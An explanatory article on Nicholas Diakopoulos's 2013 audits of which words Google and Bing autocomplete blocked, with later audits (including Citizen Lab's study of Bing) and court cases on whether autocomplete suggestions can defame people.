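# Nicholas Diakopoulos's 2013 audits of search autocomplete

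## Search autocomplete and its filters before August 2013

Nicholas Diakopoulos is a computer scientist who studies the use of computing in journalism. In 2013, while a fellow of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, he tested autocomplete, the search-engine feature that suggests whole queries while a user is still typing. He sent large batches of queries to Google and Microsoft's Bing and recorded the suggestions. According to the Online News Association's *Nick Diakopoulos*, his speaker biography from that year, he earned his doctorate at Georgia Tech, co-taught the first course in computational journalism in 2007, and worked as a science reporter at the Sacramento Bee in 2009.

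Diakopoulos published four pieces on algorithms in 2013. In August he published *Sex, Violence, and Autocomplete Algorithms*, about which words the two search engines blocked, in the online magazine Slate. For *Algorithmic Defamation* (2013), a post on his own blog and the Tow Center's, he looked for suggestions that paired companies and members of Congress with crime or sex. In October he published an essay, *Rage against the algorithms* (2013), on the blog mathbabe and in The Atlantic. He used it to call for "algorithmic accountability reporting", his name for journalism that investigates the power, biases and mistakes of algorithms. In December he described the method at length for the Tow Center in *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting* (2013).

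### How past searches become suggestions

Most suggestions begin as searches that other people have made. Antonio Gulli, who managed the feature's development at Bing, explained it in *A Deeper Look at Autosuggest* on the company's blog in March 2013, using the example of a user who types "american".

Bing stores people's queries in a trie, a tree in which each branch carries one letter. "Amex" and "america" share only the branches for a, m and e. Typing "american" leads eight branches down the tree, and every stored query below that point is a candidate suggestion, including American Express, American Idol, American Girl (a brand of dolls) and American Airlines.

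Gulli lists several signals for ranking the candidates, including how fresh a query is, how many users have submitted it and how often users have picked it from the menu, along with several hundred others. In an undated guest lecture, Microsoft described giving each stored query q an estimate P(q) of how likely a user is to want it, based on how many times people have typed it, how recently, and some further factors. When the user types a prefix, the system fetches the k highest-scoring stored queries that match it, and a ranker puts them in their final order using the user's context. This process repeats with each new letter. Once the user had typed "american ai", one candidate was so far ahead that Bing filled in "american airlines" without waiting for a click. A query that suddenly became popular could enter the trie within 5 to 15 minutes, so the same prefix might produce different suggestions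 a few hours apart, which makes the system harder to test.

Google described its own version in similar terms. It told the journalist Danny Sullivan that popularity was one factor among several and that everything it suggested came from real searches, according to his 2011 Search Engine Land article, *How Google Instant's Autocomplete Suggestions Work*. When Sullivan typed "coupons" in Orange County, California, Google suggested coupons for a Halloween event at a nearby amusement park. When he set his location to Des Moines, Iowa, Google replaced that suggestion with "coupons for best buy". The Oxford Internet Institute's *The World Through the Eyes of a Search Algorithm* (2014) adds that Google drew on its index of web pages.

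In October 2020, Google wrote that autocomplete starts with common and trending queries that match the typed letters, then adjusts for language, location and freshness. The details surely changed between 2013 and 2020, but on these points the 2020 account matches what Google told Sullivan.

### Where the removal rules enter

If autocomplete chose suggestions by popularity alone, it would show anything people often search for, including pornography. A filter therefore has to act before suggestions appear on screen. Gulli briefly mentions that while Bing fetches suggestions, other algorithms run in parallel to catch spam and adult or offensive content, but he does not explain how they identify it.

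Hazen, Olteanu and colleagues (2020) give much more detail in *On the Social and Technical Challenges of Web Search Autosuggestion Moderation*. They were Microsoft researchers writing about search engines in general, seven years after the tests, so their paper is a better guide to the kinds of filter that exist than to what either company used in 2013.

The crudest method described is a hand-made list of offensive words. The system drops any candidate suggestion that contains one. A separate list of whole queries lets a moderator block a single bad suggestion immediately after a complaint. Word lists handle context poorly, since "scum" is an insult after a person's name but harmless in "what is pond scum". Engineers therefore add templates (a name, then "is", then an insult) and classifiers trained on hand-labelled queries. Another check examines the web pages a query would return and excludes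 the query from suggestions if those pages are pornographic or carry malware. If N or more of the top candidates for a prefix are bad, the system shows no suggestions for that prefix.

Any of these can make two kinds of error. If a filter drops every candidate containing the word "girl", a user who types "american" will not see suggestions for American Girl dolls. This is a false positive, a harmless suggestion that the filter blocks. If the filter has no entry for "torrent", a word that often accompanies pirated files, the user may see "american idol torrent". When the search engine has a rule against copyright infringement, this is a false negative, a suggestion that breaks the rules but gets through. Diakopoulos points out that when engineers tune a classifier to make fewer errors of one kind, it will often make more of the other. Someone has to choose the balance, and doll buyers would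 want fewer false positives, while television studios would want fewer false negatives.

### What Google and Bing said they removed

Under Google's published rule in 2013, which Diakopoulos quoted in Slate, autocomplete left out only "a narrow class of search queries", namely those to do with copyright infringement, hate speech, violence or pornography. Google also described its suggestions as "algorithmically determined" and produced "without any human intervention". For Bing, there were only Gulli's phrases "filter spam" and "detect adult or offensive content", with no definition of "offensive".

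Google's two statements can both be true, if one reads the second narrowly. A program chooses the completions for "american", but employees decided that it should leave out pornography and what would count as pornography. Diakopoulos based his case on these decisions. If people set the criteria, it is fair to ask what the criteria are, where their boundaries lie and what mistakes the program makes applying them. Neither company had published enough to answer these questions.

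The narrow reading is also hard to reconcile with what Google had told Sullivan two years earlier. The company said its filters passed some doubtful suggestions to human reviewers, who could make mistakes. In January 2010 users had noticed that "islam is" produced no suggestions, while the same prefix for other religions produced some, including nasty ones. A person had blocked the suggestions for Islam, assuming that Google's hate rule covered religions. It did not, so nobody had set up an equivalent block for Christianity. In May 2010 Google began to filter suggestions about nationalities, and "americans are" produced none. When Sullivan checked again for his 2011 article, that filter seemed to be off, and Google was again suggesting that Americans are fat and lazy.

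Google also started removing piracy-related terms from autocomplete in January 2011. Karapapa and Borghi (2015), in *Search engine liability for autocomplete suggestions*, attribute the change to pressure from the entertainment industry and government officials. The removed terms included BitTorrent, the name of file-sharing software with many lawful uses. In July 2013, the month before Diakopoulos's Slate article, a music site reported that Google had stopped suggesting the name of Grooveshark, a free streaming service.

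Google explained in 2018 that it prefers the word "predictions" because autocomplete is meant to help users finish a search they already had in mind, not to propose new ones. Karapapa and Borghi take the existence of the filters as indirect evidence against this view, since banning a word from the menu makes most sense if seeing it there can lead people to searches they would not otherwise have made. Diakopoulos also wrote that exposure to suggestions subtly influences what people search for. Google's stated reason for filtering is that autocomplete should not shock anyone. This explains the filtering of obscenities well enough, but it explains the piracy rule poorly, since the name of a music service shocks hardly anyone.

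### The 2600 list

Outsiders had already tried once to find out which words Google filtered. On 8 September 2010 the company launched Google Instant, which showed full search results, not only suggestions, as the user typed. The next day, a Woodhull Foundation post quoted a press report in which Google explained that words like "nude" produced no instant results because it filtered for violence, hate and pornography. Google did not publish a list of the words, so 2600, a hacker magazine, compiled one with its readers' help and called it the Google Blacklist.

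Clint Boulton's *Google Instant Blacklist Attributed to Imperfect Autocomplete* (2010) reported that 2600 told readers they could test the filter by typing "puppy", which filled the screen with results, and then "bitch", which did not. According to The Week's *Google's instant search 'blacklist'*, the space for results went blank for a listed word until the user pressed enter, when the ordinary results appeared. Users could therefore still reach the results, but without being prompted.

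Most of the entries were sexual, and many of those were unsurprising, but others were harder to defend, including "lesbian", "bisexual", "amateur", "Latina" and "barenaked ladies", the name of a Canadian rock band. The Mary Sue's *What Words Does Google Instant Blacklist?* singled out "teen", "adult" and "tentacle", and reported that "I hate" also returned a blank. "Sadist", "feminazi" and "commie" were not blocked. 2600 concluded that Google kept a master list of "bad words", and argued that the episode showed how a company could filter, control and finally suppress content.

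Google disputed the master list in its reply to Boulton. A spokesperson said autocomplete had worked this way for a few years before Instant, which only made the flaws easier to see. The company said it had "a narrow set of removal policies for pornography, violence and hate speech". It applied them by algorithm because it handled more than a billion searches a day, and said removing queries was "not as simple as blacklisting particular terms and phrases". The algorithms also worked across languages, so an offensive Russian word could prevent an English user from seeing a suggestion that contained its transliteration.

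Google admitted that its algorithms might remove a query from autocomplete if its results seemed pornographic, even when the query itself broke none of the company's policies. It called the system "neither perfect nor instantaneous".

This is probably how "lesbian" ended up on the list, though Google did not explain individual words. The word itself is not pornographic, but if enough of the pages that came up for it in 2010 were, a check on results would have removed it, to the detriment of people who use it to describe themselves. Readers could not have predicted the block from Google's published policy, because the policy covered queries and the filter also depended on web pages. Karapapa and Borghi wrote in 2015 that the block on "bisexual" had persisted until recently, and mentioned a campaign against it by the advocacy group BiNet.

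Readers contributed to the 2600 list by sending in words they had found blocked. This is a good way to collect embarrassing examples, but it reveals little about how a filter behaves overall. Without a record of every word readers tried, we can't work out what share of sexual vocabulary Google blocked or how often it erred. The list also didn't compare Google with Bing.

### Testing a filter from outside

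The readers of 2600 were testing a black box, a system whose inputs and outputs anyone can see but whose inner workings are hidden. A user can type "american" and read the suggestions. Search engines keep the trie, the scores and the filter secret, partly for commercial reasons and partly because, as Hazen and colleagues note, publishing their methods would help people get around them.

Reverse engineering is the attempt to infer how such a system works from the outside, here by varying the inputs and comparing the outputs. If "american girl" produces no suggestions, for example, a researcher could try "american boy", "american doll" and "girl scouts". If only the queries containing "girl" return nothing, that word is probably the cause. Google and Bing both had an API for autocomplete, an interface through which a program can send queries and record the answers automatically. A single researcher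 could therefore run hundreds of queries from a prepared word list and record which ones returned suggestions and which did not.

An audit systematically tests an algorithm's behavior from the outside and judges it by a stated rule or norm. For example, Google's autocomplete returns no suggestions for "american girl", although Google promised to exclude only a narrow class of queries. A doll is not in that class, so the block is a mistake by the company's own rule. The published policies of Google and Bing were vague, but Diakopoulos could use them to choose which subjects to test and to judge the results.

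Diakopoulos treated a query that returned no suggestions as a blocked term, though he said only that an empty result "likely" meant blocking. The Oxford Internet Institute notes that Google may also offer no suggestions when a search is not popular enough or became popular too recently. That explanation is hard to believe for a common word like "lesbian", but it may well be right for obscure slang or a long phrase that few people have ever typed.

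## August 2013: testing which words Google and Bing blocked

For his article in Slate, Diakopoulos tested two of the subjects that Google had promised to keep out of autocomplete: pornography and violence. He compiled 110 sex-related words from academic linguists and Urban Dictionary, a website where users define slang. He ran each word through the Google and Bing APIs, first on its own and then with "child" in front. For violence, he used 348 verbs, such as "brutalize" and "choke", from a Random House list of violent actions.

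The article referred readers to his blog for details of the method, but that post does not turn up in searches today. The surviving accounts are the article itself and a few pages of the Tow Center report that Diakopoulos finished in December. Neither gives the dates or location of his queries, though autocomplete suggestions vary with both.

### The sex-related words

Google and Bing both offered suggestions for most clinical terms for parts of the body. Both also completed "prostitute", with suggestions such as phone numbers and websites. Bing offered suggestions for more of the 110 words than Google did.

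Diakopoulos warned against concluding that Google was stricter, because Bing had ways of handling rude words other than blocking all suggestions. For "dick", Google gave no suggestions, while Bing removed the obscene ones and left the clean ones, including the retailer Dick's Sporting Goods. Bing treated some other words as typing errors, so "jizz" brought up suggestions about jazz.

Bing's most surprising block was "homosexual". When Diakopoulos asked about it, a Microsoft spokesperson replied that "seemingly benign queries can lead to adult content" and that Bing therefore filters them. A similar check on results probably put "lesbian" on the 2600 list three years earlier.

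Microsoft's explanation seems incomplete, though. Bing completed "masturbate", which probably led to at least as much adult content as "homosexual" did. Perhaps Bing checked each candidate suggestion separately, and the popular searches beginning with "masturbate" were mostly requests for medical advice. Or perhaps an employee had put "homosexual" on a list of blocked words. Diakopoulos could have narrowed down the possibilities by opening the results for both words and counting the adult pages, but neither of his accounts describes such a check.

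### The same words with "child" in front

Adding "child" to a search made both search engines much stricter, but some combinations still produced suggestions that sexualised children. A few appeared on both Google and Bing, others only on Google, and several pointed towards pictures or films. These were the most serious false negatives in the study. Diakopoulos found it hard to believe that two companies with so much money and technology had missed them.

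A Google representative acknowledged that the company sometimes missed things. A committee met periodically to review complaints and propose changes, which engineers built into the next version of the algorithm. Google made hundreds of such updates a year. Microsoft said it was also continually improving its filters and would remove any suggestions related to child pornography that people reported. Both companies relied partly on complaints, which are a weak safeguard for these queries because the people most likely to type them are probably the least likely to report what they see.

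In the Tow Center report, Diakopoulos wrote that some of the suggestions "lead to child pornography". Neither account describes him opening the search results, and he had good reason not to, since US law makes it a crime to knowingly open such images. His evidence therefore concerns only the wording of the suggestions. The results may have contained less of this material than the suggestions implied, if the companies filtered results more carefully.

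Google now also places a box above the results when someone searches for child sexual abuse material. Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026) evaluated this box in *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, comparing an earlier version with a new one that focuses on the consequences and on where to find therapy.

### The violent verbs

Diakopoulos put each of the 348 verbs into two templates, "How to X" and "How can I X". Both accounts discuss the results only for Google, whose published rule, unlike Bing's, mentioned violence.

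Diakopoulos collected about 14,000 suggestions. Many were about video games, such as how to beat a boss. To find the ones about real victims, he kept only those that contained a word from his lists of terms for men, women, people and animals. This left fewer than 1,000, which he could read himself.

Two templates and 348 verbs make 696 queries, and Google's API returned up to 20 suggestions per query, so Diakopoulos could have collected at most 13,920 suggestions from Google. If he rounded that up to 14,000, nearly every query returned a full list, and Google was blocking very few of the verbs. Otherwise, he ran more queries than he described or included some from Bing.

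Google blocked suggestions for a few violent phrases, including "how to brutalize", but let through suggestions about mutilating and raping people and about killing pets. Diakopoulos argued that Google should also block the ones about animals because such cruelty is wrong. Google's rule mentioned only "violence", not its victims, so he was relying on his own moral judgment as much as on the company's promise.

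Diakopoulos's word lists saved him a lot of reading, but he never saw suggestions about violence that used none of the listed words. So the test could show that Google's filter had serious gaps, but not how common they were.

### Does an empty list mean a block?

Rare queries can also return no suggestions. In *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions*, Hiemstra (2020) built an autocomplete system from queries that AOL users had typed in 2006, with no filter for offensive content. On average, the system returned ten suggestions for the first letter of a query, 8.15 for the first word, 4.40 for the first two words and 3.06 for the first four.

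A two-word query tends to get fewer suggestions than a one-word query even without any filtering. This complicates the test with "child", since adding the word made each query both more objectionable and rarer. Google had far more queries to draw on than Hiemstra's 3.3 million, so rarity would have mattered less, but "child" followed by obscure slang would be rare on any search engine. Diakopoulos could have separated the effects of filtering and rarity by also testing "child" with harmless words that are just as uncommon.

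Counting blocked words also misses partial removal. If eight of the ten candidate suggestions for a word are obscene, one search engine might remove only those eight while another suppresses the whole list. Both filtered out the same eight obscene suggestions, but only the second counts as blocking the word. Google could therefore look stricter than Bing by this measure even if Bing removed more suggestions overall. A fair comparison would require the unfiltered lists, which only the companies have.

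The results also depend on the choice of words. Diakopoulos picked the 110 himself and acknowledged that he could have used many others. With more clinical terms on the list, both search engines would have looked more lenient. He also warned that Google might have changed its algorithm by the time anyone read the article. A single round of queries is not enough to tell a lasting rule from a temporary fault.

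### What the API returned and what users saw

Google's API returned 20 suggestions, but users saw only 4 or 10, depending on the settings. Bing's returned 12, and users saw 8. Diakopoulos did not report suggestions that would never have appeared on screen.

The difference hardly affects his list of blocked words, since users would see no suggestions if the API returned none. It matters more for the offensive suggestions that weren't blocked. If the API and the screen used the same order, Google users who saw ten suggestions would have seen the one in seventh place, but those who saw four would not. Neither account gives the positions of the suggestions it quotes, so it is unclear how many people would have seen each one.

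### Citizen Lab's test of Bing

Later researchers avoided several of these problems. The most thorough test is *Bada Bing, Bada Boom* (2022), in which the Toronto research group Citizen Lab looked for people whose names Bing left out of its suggestions. It took the names from Wikipedia biographies with at least 1,000 views in September 2021. This gave 97,698 names in English letters and 7,186 in Chinese characters, and left much less room for hand-picking than a list of slang does.

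For each name, Citizen Lab sent Bing three queries: the name without its last letter, the full name, and the full name followed by a space. If none of the suggestions contained the name, Citizen Lab called the name "suggestionless". This definition also covers cases where Bing offers suggestions for something else, as it did when it suggested "jazz" for "jizz".

Citizen Lab then checked how often people had searched for each name that returned no suggestions. Most had little or no search volume, so the most likely explanation was that they were unpopular. An empty list alone therefore doesn't show that a name was blocked. Citizen Lab counted a name as censored only if Bing had recorded at least 35 searches for it in the region over the previous six months.

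In the US English version of Bing, 641 names in English letters met this test, and 436 of them belonged to people connected with pornography or other erotic material. Among names in Chinese characters, 32 met it, and 30 of those were politically sensitive in China. In a random sample of 120 comparably popular names that Bing did suggest, only 11 were politically sensitive there.

Bing blocked only eight Chinese names spelled in English letters. All eight were politically sensitive, versus 18 of the 120 names in a comparison sample. Citizen Lab used Fisher's test to calculate how likely this would be if Bing's omissions were unrelated to politics. The two groups together contain 128 names, 26 of them sensitive. The chance that eight names drawn at random from the 128 would all be sensitive is 26/128 × 25/127 × … × 19/121, or about one in a million.

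The cutoff of 35 searches is open to criticism. Citizen Lab chose it because names above it tended to fall into predictable categories, such as pornography or Chinese politics, which favours the conclusion that Bing was targeting those categories. However, the differences look too large for the cutoff to explain, and Citizen Lab also ran a test without one. It entered all 366 days of the year in words, and in the US version only "june fourth", the date of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, returned no suggestions. The other 365 dates provide a harmless comparison, which the 2013 study lacked.

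Microsoft told Vice, "Not seeing an autosuggestion does not mean it has been blocked." The company said it had found and fixed a misconfiguration that kept valid suggestions from appearing. Citizen Lab replied that it knew of no change in Bing's tendency to omit politically sensitive suggestions, and it had run the test of dates after receiving Microsoft's answer. Its researchers could not establish why Bing omitted these names in North America, but thought the cause might be an unintended leak from Bing's censorship in China.

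### How a filter can produce both kinds of result

Citizen Lab guessed that Bing fetches more than eight candidates, removes those that match a forbidden pattern, and shows the first eight that remain. This would help explain why Diakopoulos found blank lists for some words and cleaned-up lists for others. When a user types "xi", many candidates are unrelated to China's president, Xi Jinping, so the list is full but omits him. When the user types "xi j", every candidate contains his name, so the list is empty. A researcher who tested only "xi" would therefore miss a block that the same filter would reveal for "xi j". Citizen Lab knew of no test that could confirm this mechanism.

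Bing's filter also unintentionally blocked suggestions for Dick Cheney and Dick Van Dyke, apparently because of their first name. In 2013 Bing had removed the obscene suggestions for "dick" and kept the ones for sporting goods, so its filtering of at least this word seems to have become less precise.

Bing failed to block other names when punctuation followed them. For "hillary clinton", it suggested odd phrases such as "hillary clinton-age". People searched for that phrase 13,710 times between October 2021 and April 2022, more often than for "hillary clinton age", which Bing did not suggest. Hardly anyone would type the hyphen unprompted, so most of them presumably clicked the suggestion.

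This shows that people use the menu, but many of them may have wanted to know Clinton's age anyway. Hiemstra cites better evidence that suggestions change what people look for. After Google stopped suggesting an antisemitic question in 2016, people asked it about 10% less often over the next 12 months than in the 12 months before. There was no comparison group, so some of the fall may have had other causes.

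### Later audits and wider rules

Most other audits since 2013 have looked at stereotypes. In *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious* (2021), Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij collected about 2,000 stereotypes of 274 social groups from Google, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo. Google offered no completions for the groups that people most often target, and most of the offensive suggestions came from Yahoo. Hazen and colleagues noted in 2020 that neither Google nor Bing completed "jews are", "muslims are" or "catholics are". Google had therefore ended the uneven treatment of religions that its users noticed in 2010.

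The filters still covered some groups much better than others. In *Which Stereotypes Are Moderated and Under-Moderated in Search Engine Autocompletion?*, Leidinger and Rogers (2023) tested the same three search engines and found heavy moderation for sexual orientation, religion, political groups and peoples, but less for age and gender. Leidinger's slides on the study describe one search engine that returned nothing for the heavily moderated groups and another that allowed stereotypes in most categories. A decade after the 2013 study, therefore, some search engines still blocked everything while others removed only a little. More recently, Ha, Kong and Jhaver (2025) audited YouTube's suggestions about four racial groups in *Examining racial stereotypes in YouTube autocomplete suggestions*.

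Google has widened its published rules since Diakopoulos tested them. According to Search Engine Journal, Google extended them to cover predictions that people could reasonably see as hateful or prejudiced towards individuals or groups, and predictions that "advocate, glorify or trivialize violence". Google may keep such a prediction if it clearly comes from a song lyric or a book title.

Google's filter let through instructions for hurting people in 2013, but a broader rule on violence can cause more false positives. In the summer of 2024, users noticed that Google was not suggesting searches about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. The Post Millennial, a conservative outlet, quoted Google's explanation that its system removes predictions "associated with political violence" and that nobody had taken manual action.

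In 2022, Citizen Lab knew of no public guidelines that would explain Bing's choices. Jhaver (2026) found in *Users' Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions* that users wanted more say in such decisions, including controls of their own, and wanted companies to be open about what they remove.

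## 2013 and after: can a search suggestion defame someone?

In May 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that Google could be liable for suggesting "Scientology" and "fraud" after a businessman's name. Diakopoulos opened *Algorithmic Defamation* with this case and asked whether a program could find others like it among the millions of suggestions that nobody had taken to court.

### The German ruling

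The businessman, whom the court called R.S., had founded a company that sold food supplements and cosmetics. In May 2010 he found that Google completed his name with "Scientology" and "Betrug", the German word for fraud. He said he had no connection with Scientology, had committed no fraud and was not under investigation. He also said that no search result linked him to either word. He and the company sued to stop the suggestions, and he also asked for damages.

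Two courts in Cologne ruled for Google. The appeal court thought users would take a suggestion to mean only that other people had searched for those words together, or that the words appeared on pages Google linked to. It reasoned that because this was true, R.S. had to put up with the suggestion.

The BGH overturned this decision in *Google "Autocomplete"* (2013). Google designs the feature to be useful and favours the combinations people search for most, so users expect a suggestion to relate to the name they typed. Anyone who sees "fraud" after R.S.'s name will infer some factual link between the two. The court also held that the suggestion was Google's own content, not its users', because Google's program had analysed the searches and put the words together. The company therefore could not rely on the German law that protects hosts of other people's material.

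This did not make Google liable for every false suggestion. The BGH said developing the software was a lawful business, so Google could be at fault only for failing to take precautions. Checking every suggestion in advance would make autocomplete unreasonably hard to run, if not impossible. The court accepted that preventive filters might be necessary for child pornography, but thought no filter could catch every false claim about a person in advance. Google therefore has to act once it knows of a violation. If the person affected reports one, Google must prevent such violations in future.

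The case then went back to Cologne, where the outcome in April 2014 depended on how Google had responded to complaints. Google had removed "fraud" promptly, so that part of the claim failed. It had at first refused to remove "Scientology", so R.S. won on that word but received no damages.

### From an association to an accusation

Diakopoulos took his definition of defamation from the Digital Media Law Project at Harvard's Berkman Center: a false statement of fact that exposes someone to hatred, ridicule or contempt, causes others to shun them, or injures their business. He thought it "indisputable" that autocomplete can defame people, since it can associate a person's name with unsavory behavior.

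Whether a suggestion such as "R.S. fraud" defames someone is disputable, because nobody can call it true or false until a reader supplies the missing verb. R.S. might have committed fraud, suffered it or written a book about it. Google's defence relied on this ambiguity. Vogel (2014), in *Google Autocomplete's Brushes With Libel*, quoted the company's position that predictions are "possible search terms, not statements".

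The BGH answered that users fill the gap in a predictable way. That is plausible, but the court cited no survey to support it. R.S. had submitted a survey in Cologne, but the judges there found it unpersuasive and declined to commission another because they counted themselves as average users. The BGH then reached the opposite conclusion about the average user.

If the BGH was right that a search engine has to act only once it is notified, someone must first notice the false suggestion. A person who never searches for their own name may not find out why employers have stopped calling. Diakopoulos proposed using algorithms to monitor other algorithms. A program would collect suggestions in bulk and pick out the few that might be defamatory for a person to read.

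### 80,000 suggestions about companies and politicians

Diakopoulos took company names from the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, and put each into six templates: "X", "X company", "X is", "X has", "X company is" and "X company has". He took politicians' names from a list of members of Congress from the Sunlight Foundation, which campaigned for open government. He queried each member's first and last name, alone and with "representative" or "senator" in front. Google and Bing together returned almost 80,000 suggestions.

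This is well below the maximum. Six templates for 500 companies make 3,000 queries, and two for each of about 535 members of Congress make another 1,070. If the APIs had the same limits as in his Slate test, each query could return 20 suggestions from Google and 12 from Bing, or about 130,000 in all. Many queries therefore returned short lists, probably because few people begin a search with a phrase like "Torchmark company has".

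Diakopoulos kept only the suggestions that contained a word from a list of sexual terms or a list of crime terms from the Cambridge dictionary. He read the ones about companies and found 24 that could be taken as accusing a company of wrongdoing, such as corruption, scams, fraud or theft. Even if each concerned a different company, they would cover fewer than 5% of the companies in the index.

The word lists left out some kinds of harm. They would have caught "fraud" after R.S.'s name but probably not "Scientology", which is neither a crime nor a sexual term. They may also have missed financial trouble. Karapapa and Borghi list a US lawsuit by Guy Hingston, whose name Google associated with bankruptcy, and a Munich case about a company whose name it associated with insolvency. The count of 24 therefore probably leaves out some damaging suggestions. It may also include some that were not defamatory,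 because Diakopoulos did not establish that any of them was false.

### Torchmark, Gerald Connolly and Joe Barton

When Diakopoulos typed the name of Torchmark, an American insurer, into Bing, the second suggestion was "torchmark corporation job scam". He could not tell without much more digging whether the company was involved in a scam or there were only rumours about suspicious emails. If the rumours were false, the suggestion might be defamatory. But if Bing removed it and the rumours turned out to be true, Bing would have hidden a warning from job seekers, and people would ask why it was protecting the company. It is also possible that swindlers were posing as Torchmark's recruiters, in which case the company would be innocent but the warning would still be useful.

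Gerald Connolly was a congressman from Virginia. Google completed his name with "armed robbery" because another Gerald Connolly, in Canada, had committed one. The association was true of the Canadian, and would mislead only users who had the congressman in mind. When Diakopoulos typed "representative Gerald Connolly", the suggestion disappeared. He concluded that Google had used the title to work out which Connolly he meant.

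A simpler explanation is that adding "representative" made the query rarer, as adding "child" did in the Slate test, so Google may have had no "representative gerald connolly armed robbery" to suggest. Adding a title could therefore remove an accusation from the suggestions whether or not it was true.

For the congressman Joe Barton, Bing suggested "joe barton scam" with and without "representative". Diakopoulos considered this a more legitimate instance of defamation. The title makes it more likely that people were searching for the politician and not a namesake, but it doesn't show whether there was a scam. Barton would also have had a harder case than R.S. in court. Under US law, a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the possibility. When a program generates suggestions by counting queries, the company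 that runs it isn't aware that a suggestion may be false, at least until someone complains.

The test therefore produced leads for a reporter. To turn the Torchmark suggestion into a finding, someone would have had to call the company, look for complaints from job applicants and trace the emails. Diakopoulos's program cut the reading to a manageable amount but did none of this checking.

### Who is responsible for a suggestion?

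In 2012 Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former German president, sued Google because it completed her name with "escort" and "prostitute". A Google spokesman said that suggestions "reflect the actual search terms of all users", according to a Der Spiegel article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI systems. By that reasoning, the people who searched for a term are responsible for the suggestion.

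Google did not apply this principle consistently, because it was already deciding by country which of its users' searches to reflect. Internet Monitor's *Automating Slanderous Search* pointed out that the company kept Holocaust denial out of its suggestions in German but not in the United States.

The "all users" whose searches shape a suggestion can be very few people. The philosophers Miller and Record, in *Responsible epistemic technologies*, describe an Israeli defamation case in which the plaintiff's lawyers manipulated Google into completing the judge's name with "takes chocolate milk". The lawyers said they could as easily have made it "takes bribe". This would be difficult to do to a celebrity, but a small group can outnumber everyone else who searches for an obscure person. By 2013 a company called brand.com was selling a "Google Suggest Plan" to people who wanted to keep unpleasant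 associations out of the suggestions about them.

Miller and Record argue by elimination that search companies bear most of the responsibility. The people who searched for "Bettina Wulff prostitute" could not be held responsible as a group, since they had nothing in common except the words they typed. Each one had a tiny effect on what others saw, had no control over it, and may have had a good reason for the search, such as finding out whether the rumour was false. The algorithm could not be held responsible either, because it could not judge which suggestions were harmful or untrue. Only the company could change how the feature worked.

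Miller and Record's argument about the algorithm is weaker now than when they made it. They thought the technology of the time couldn't handle context, but today's language models handle it well. A model can identify "torchmark corporation job scam" as a possible accusation, though those four words are not enough to establish whether Torchmark did anything wrong.

Miller and Record answer the objection that removing suggestions is censorship by pointing out that the search results stay the same. Anyone curious about Wulff's alleged past can still type the whole phrase. They oppose showing that phrase to people who typed only her name. Citing research on how people forget where they learned something, they argue that a user might dismiss the suggestion at first and later remember it as a fact.

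Miller and Record would have companies remove suggestions that result from organised manipulation, perpetuate damaging stereotypes about disadvantaged groups or libel individuals. In their conclusion, however, they replace the last category with suggestions that "associate negative characteristics with specific individuals", which is much broader than libel. It would also cover the suggestion "fraud" after a convicted swindler's name, and removing that could cost the next victim money. Miller and Record acknowledge the risk that users will think they have the whole story when the search engine has left part of it out.

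### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 presents American plaintiffs with an obstacle that R.S. did not face. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. So if Torchmark had sued Microsoft, the court would have had to decide who provided the suggestion "torchmark corporation job scam". The claim that suggestions merely reflect users' searches, which failed in Germany, could be a complete defence in the United States.

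The essay *Search Engine Liability for Autocomplete Defamation* (2013) considers two ways around this. In Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com, a federal appeals court denied a flatmate-finding website protection for discriminatory preferences because the site had required users to state them and so had helped create the content. Google, similarly, arguably helps create its suggestions. The essay rejects this argument because of its policy implications.

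It prefers an argument from Batzel v. Smith, in which the same appeals court held that Section 230 covers material from another person only if that person seemed to be providing it for publication online. People who type a query want to find something, and most would be surprised to learn that they had published the query. This argument is narrower because it depends on what the user was doing, not on how much the search engine contributed. It would leave search engines protected for the ordinary web pages in their results, since the people who wrote those pages meant to publish them.

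Section 230 has also become less effective at ending lawsuits early. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the law is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick (2026) criticises the ruling in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, arguing that the law's main benefit was getting bad cases dismissed before they became expensive. A company may still remove a suggestion to avoid legal costs, even if it expects to win.

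### Hong Kong and Australia

Courts elsewhere were more willing to hear these cases. According to 2014 reports in the AI Incident Database's *Defamation via AutoComplete*, a Hong Kong court allowed the tycoon Albert Yeung to sue Google for completing his name with "triad", the term for the city's organised crime groups. Google argued that having to police suggestions could compromise the "entire basis of the internet". The court decided only that Yeung had "a good arguable case" that Google was the publisher.

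A judge in South Australia went further in October 2015. In Duffy v Google, he held the company liable for defamatory suggestions because it had known about them and had not removed them within a reasonable time, as Sookman (2015) explained in *Google liable for defamation through search and autocomplete features*. The plaintiff had not asked for damages for the period before she notified Google. The Hong Kong ruling, which had decided that a case deserved a hearing, helped support the finding of liability. According to a commentary in the AI Incident Database, the judge called it the "only authority" on the point.

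Milorad Trkulja's case reached the High Court of Australia in 2018. A gunman had shot Trkulja in the back in a Melbourne restaurant in 2004. He sued Google because its image results mixed photographs of him with those of convicted criminals, and because of what autocomplete predicted for his name. The High Court let the action continue without deciding whether Google had defamed him. His complaint resembles Connolly's problem in that a program counting how often words occur together does not distinguish a criminal from a victim, or from a congressman with the same name.

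### From suggestions to AI answers

Cetrola, Gray and Boichak (2025), in *From autocomplete to ChatGPT*, reviewed autocomplete cases from Australia, Hong Kong and Germany and argued that they hold lessons for systems built on large language models. The differences between the two technologies mostly favour people suing over chatbot output. Google can blame its users for autocomplete suggestions, which usually repeat queries that someone typed, but a chatbot composes new text, so its maker has nobody so obvious to blame. A chatbot also writes in full sentences, so a court does not have to interpret a fragment such as "R.S. fraud".

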